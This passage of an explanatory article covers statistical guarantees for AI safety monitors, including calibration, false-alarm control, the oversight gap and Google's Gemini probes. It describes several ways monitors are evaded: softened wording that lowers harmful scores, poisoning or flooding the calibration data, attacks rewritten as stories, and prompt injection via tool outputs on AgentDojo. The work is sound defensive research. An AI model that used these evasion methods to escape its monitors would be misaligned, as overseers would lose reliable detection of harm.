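At 2.7% contamination, the optimal rule raises an alarm for only 30% of scores above 2.5, chosen at random. Few operators would accept it, and the extreme contamination it protects against may be unrealistic. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2017) similarly criticizes contamination models for allowing extreme values that almost never occur in practice.

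Even with many observations, clipping may remove much of the evidence a safety monitor needs. Suppose an agent works normally for nine steps, each scoring 0, and steals a password in the tenth, which scores 20. The unclipped total is 20, which favours harm. Clipping each score to ±3 reduces the total to 3, which is much weaker evidence. Huber noted that observations that disagree with the majority might be a prime source of information, though he meant information for improving the model.

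If harm is confined to one step, a monitor could raise an alarm when any step's score exceeds a threshold. For a ten-step task with an overall false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 3.09, which catches 46% of harmful steps whose scores follow N(3,1). But this rule is very sensitive to contamination. If 1% of harmless steps can have any score, the false positive rate for the whole task can rise to about 10%. The designer has to judge whether an isolated extreme score is more likely to be an error or an attack, because this can't be determined from the contamination model.

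Clipping also fails when the same problem affects every observation. If soft wording lowers all ten of a harmful agent's scores from 3 to 1, each score contributes −1.5 to the total. Clipping the contributions at ±3 leaves the total at −15, because none of them exceeds the limits.

If 20% of harmful cases are contaminated, meaning an adversary can give them any score, a threshold of 2.33 still catches at least 60% of harmful cases overall, but possibly none of the contaminated ones. Everyone who sends harmful requests may adapt to the detector, in which case all harmful cases are contaminated and the guaranteed detection rate falls to zero.

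A limit on how far each case can move is then more useful than a limit on how many cases can change. When every harmful score can fall by 1, the adversarial total variation gives an error floor of 16%. A total variation neighbourhood around N(3,1) needs a radius of 0.38 to include that shift. A neighbourhood that large also includes more damaging changes, so the lowest achievable worst-case error is 26%, even when the harmless distribution is known exactly.

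## Which guarantees survive without knowing the distributions?

Huber's test still requires descriptions of typical harmless and harmful cases. A developer who only wants to limit false alarms can do so without either description, by ranking the scores of a sample of harmless cases.

### Calibration on harmless cases

The developer first freezes the detector, then scores n harmless cases not used to train it. The alarm goes off only when a new case scores higher than all n. If the new case is harmless and comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). With n = 99, the chance is at most 1%. This bound depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds whatever the shape of their distribution.

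Conformal prediction generalises this idea. It gives each new case the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the chosen limit on the false positive rate.

The limit holds on average over possible calibration samples. If none of a developer's 99 cases falls in the top 1% of harmless scores, the false positive rate will exceed 1% for as long as the threshold is in use. The probability of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

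Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a method that limits this risk to a chosen level δ. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the risk is at most (1 − α)ⁿ, so the developer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, the minimum is 299. The same calculation applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If it raises no alarm on 299 independent harmless cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%.

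A threshold set with the minimum sample is usually stricter than necessary. In the running example, the highest of 299 harmless scores is typically about 2.83, and a threshold there catches 57% of harmful cases instead of 75%. With 3,000 harmless cases, the developer can set the threshold at the 21st highest score with the same confidence. That threshold is typically about 2.46 and catches 70%.

The more common practice is to pick the lowest threshold that meets the target false positive rate on the sample. Tong and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times with a 5% target, and the actual false positive rate exceeded 5% about half the time. Cross-validation did no better.

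Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested conformal calibration on filters for phishing and spam. When they prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate emails, it returned only 11 distinct scores. A threshold chosen on validation data for a 1% false positive rate produced 4.0% on test emails. Calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced this to 0.8%, and the true positive rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The true positive rate fell further with GPT-4o, from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o's scores were so coarse that neighbouring thresholds gave false positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, and only the stricter threshold met the 1% target. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and a true positive rate of 73.2%.

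### What the calibration cases must resemble

These guarantees assume that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. Bista and colleagues state that if the calibration and deployment distributions of harmless cases differ by a total variation distance of ε, the limit rises from α to α + ε. In the earlier example of a detector calibrated on everyday conversations but used among security professionals, the distance is 0.38, so a 1% limit becomes 39%. The actual rate is 9%, but a developer who knew only the distance could not rule out a higher rate.

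Shifts between sources of legitimate email had a smaller effect in Bista and colleagues' study. One classifier was calibrated to flag 1% of legitimate emails from the company Enron, and it flagged 2.1% of those from another public collection.

Differences in computing set-up can also change a probe's verdicts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained probes under one batch size and numerical precision, then tested them on the same examples under others. When the probes read a fixed prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. But rounding differences sometimes led the model to generate different words, and on those examples 12.9% of verdicts changed. The changes were about equally common in both classes, and the AUROC barely moved.

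If harm is rare, a developer can calibrate on ordinary traffic without labelling it. When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of containing any harmful ones, and including a harmful conversation would usually make the threshold stricter.

### Why adversaries threaten detection more than false alarms

An adversary who rewrites harmful messages doesn't change what harmless users send. In the running example, lowering every harmful score by 1 reduces the true positive rate from 75% to 37%, but the false positive rate stays at 1%. Most harmless users never think about the detector, and those who do would try to avoid triggering it. A guarantee about the false positive rate can therefore hold however well an adversary disguises harm. But it doesn't limit how much harm the detector misses, as Chen and colleagues note about calibrating their anomaly scores.

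Bista and colleagues point out an exception, since an adversary may be able to tamper with the calibration data. If 30 of the 3,000 calibration messages were attacks scoring 10, the 21st highest score would be 10. The false positive guarantee would still hold, but the detector would catch almost nothing. An adversary could also flood the service with bland messages. If these made up half of the calibration sample, the false positive rate for real users would roughly double.

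Developers can calibrate detection in the same way by setting the threshold on harmful examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) does this for a guard that flags unsupported citations. After calibration on 1,375 unsupported examples, the guard met its target detection rate on held-out data from the same source. The guarantee depended on unsupported citations in deployment resembling those in the calibration set. Recalibrating on deployment data restored the guarantee but gave people more citations to review. Against an adversary, a developer can recalibrate only after someone has found examples of the new attack.

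Held-out harmful examples can also put a lower limit on a detector's true positive rate at a fixed threshold. If the detector catches 70 of 100 independent harmful cases, its true positive rate is above 61% with 95% confidence, but only for harmful cases drawn from the same distribution as those 100.

### Learning the rule as well as the threshold

So far the score has been fixed, but a developer who also has to choose the rule, such as the weights of a probe, needs harmful examples to compare the candidates. Neyman–Pearson classification is the problem of learning from data which rule in a given class misses the least harm while keeping the false positive rate below a limit.

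Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, calculate how many harmful examples are needed to learn a detector when the two distributions could be anything. For most classes of rules, the worst-case excess miss rate over the best rule in the class shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of harmful examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the class's complexity. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, d is 4,097, so an excess of 10 percentage points would require about 410,000 harmful examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Many real distributions are easier and would require fewer.

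Thresholds on a fixed score are a special case because a lower threshold flags everything a higher one does. If the developer knows the harmless distribution, the lowest threshold that meets the false-positive limit is therefore the best for any harmful distribution, so choosing it normally requires no harmful examples. This is why calibration on harmless cases works, but it makes the detector optimal only among thresholds on that score.

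The √(d/n) result assumes that the harmful examples are independent draws from the distribution the detector will face. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, relax this assumption by letting the developer learn from a related source in which both harmless and harmful cases may be distributed differently. Earlier work allowed only the harmful distribution to differ. Their procedure reduces errors when the source is informative and adapts when it isn't, so misleading data do not make the detector worse.

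### Alarms over a whole task

If a monitor checks an AI agent at every step with a 1% false positive rate, and the steps are independent, a harmless 100-step task has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The developer can avoid this by treating each task as one calibration case and using the highest step score as the task's score.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a single threshold so that the chance of any alarm during a safe conversation or chain of reasoning stays below a target. One version meets the target on average, and a stricter one meets it with high probability. In their experiments, both versions controlled false alarms and detected problems earlier than more complex sequential tests.

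The share of unsafe cases they caught depended on the score. It was close to 100% on a dataset for which the scoring model had been specially trained, but below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. In a test on mathematical errors with a 30% false alarm target, replacing a dedicated scoring model with the generating model's own confidence in its words cut the detection rate from over 90% to about 50%.

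Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied similar calibration to activation monitors and found that a high AUROC often did not lead to a useful alarm. On a dataset of high-stakes conversations, a monitor combining activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught 64% of high-stakes cases when its threshold was certified for a false positive rate of at most 5%.

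The results were worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attack. Another probe, calibrated on 100 cases for a 10% false alarm rate, raised false alarms on 18.7% of the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

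On a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao did not count this as a success.

### The oversight gap

Gao also proves that activations contain no information about harm beyond what is in the full input. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the input, so any rule that uses activations can be written as a rule on the input that runs the model first. The result assumes that the input includes everything the model read, such as hidden instructions from the operator, and it places no limit on computing power. A probe can still outperform a practical text classifier because the model has already done much of the computation needed to extract the relevant information.

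The proof concerns the best possible monitor, and real monitors may fall far short of it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures this shortfall as

oversight gap = (1/2 + TV/2) − the monitor's balanced accuracy,

where 1/2 + TV/2 is the ceiling set by the total variation distance. A monitor at 50% has no gap if TV is 0, because nothing could do better. At the same accuracy with a TV of 1, it has missed everything that was detectable.

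Xu built a dataset for which the ceiling is known exactly. In each transcript, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, and the assistant gives either the user's own or another customer's. Both values came from the same pool, and a coin toss decided which belonged to the user, so a single transcript contained no evidence of a leak. Xu then set TV to exactly λ by replacing a fraction λ of the leaked values with values of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address.

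Nine language models acting as monitors scored about 50% when λ was 0, the best possible score. When λ was 1, a 20-line program that checked the type of each value scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Xu added one sentence telling the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind. Average accuracy across the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Much of the gap therefore arose because the monitors had not been told what to check.

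Xu divides the gap into harm that a monitor could not detect without background knowledge it lacks and harm that it could have detected but didn't. In a control experiment, the leaked value was always the same ordinary-looking member of the pool. The ceiling was 100%, but reaching it required knowing which member Xu had chosen, and the models stayed at chance.

When a single transcript contains no evidence, the operator has to collect more data. Xu gave monitors a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed, along with a rule for comparing the two runs. Their average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 50.4% when Xu asked them to imagine the second run instead.

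The ceiling can rarely be computed on real data because the total variation distance (TV) is unknown. Even Xu's first, handwritten version of the dataset had a different ceiling from the intended one. Two language models had classified all 40 of its kinds of personal detail as giving no clue to a leak. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the request.

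One way to approach optimal performance is to estimate the likelihood ratio from data, but Kalan and Kpotufe note that the error can shrink exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. If the error shrank as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions, halving it in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as much data.

A better detector can at least show that a weaker one has a gap. On Gao's high-stakes conversations, a word-based text classifier caught 37.8% of cases with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Adding activations raised the detection rate to 64.2% and the false positive rate to 0.7%, so balanced accuracy rose from 68.7% to 81.8%. Since the activations add no information to the full text, the word-based classifier had an oversight gap of at least 13 points at its chosen threshold, apart from sampling error. The better detector's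 own gap remains unknown.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how much detection can depend on the kind of input. Google's researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini. They chose thresholds on validation data, then tested the detectors on different kinds of prompts. The table compares three probes with a version of Gemini prompted to act as a classifier.

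| Test data | Linear probe | Attention probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed: short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed: long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed: multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
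| False alarms: short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

In the long prompts, a short harmful request was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of words of ordinary code, so the linear probe's averaging diluted the signal almost completely. The sliding-window probe computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 3%, even though the training data contained no long prompts.

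Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless ones. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked well, but took 22 times the resources.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The researchers got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they sent 8% of cases, the combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

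### When harm is rare

When choosing thresholds, the Google researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. The share of cases that are harmful, called the base rate, determines how many alarms are real.

If π is the base rate,

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the running example's rates of 75% and 1%, and one harmful conversation in 10,000, only 0.7% of alarms are real.

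For half of the alarms to be real, the true positive rate would have to be 9,999 times the false positive rate. In the running example, this requires a threshold of about 4.25, at which the detector catches only 11% of harmful conversations and flags about one in 94,000 harmless ones. Certifying that false positive rate with 95% confidence would take about 280,000 harmless conversations without an alarm.

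A second check on flagged conversations is usually more practical. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes errors independently of it, 36% of the conversations that both flag are harmful, and the two checks in sequence catch 56% of all harmful conversations. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, as Karne found with softly worded requests, so the benefit has to be measured.

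### What a complete claim should state

Gao proposes that every claim about an activation monitor specify eight things, including what the monitor is meant to detect, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case, and how the developer set the threshold. The list has no separate entries for the base rate or what an adversary can do, but both greatly affect what a claim means in practice.

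A complete claim should describe the harmless and harmful distributions, the threshold, the base rate, the shifts that the developer tested and the adversary that the claim allows for. For the running example, it might read:

"We set the threshold at the 21st highest score among 3,000 harmless conversations, drawn independently from last month's traffic. On traffic of that kind, the false positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The detector caught 70 of 100 held-out harmful conversations written by our testers. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, about 1% of alarms will be real. Among security professionals, the false positive rate was 7%. If an adversary can lower every harmful score by 1, the detector catches about 32%. We have not tested stronger adversaries or other kinds of harm."
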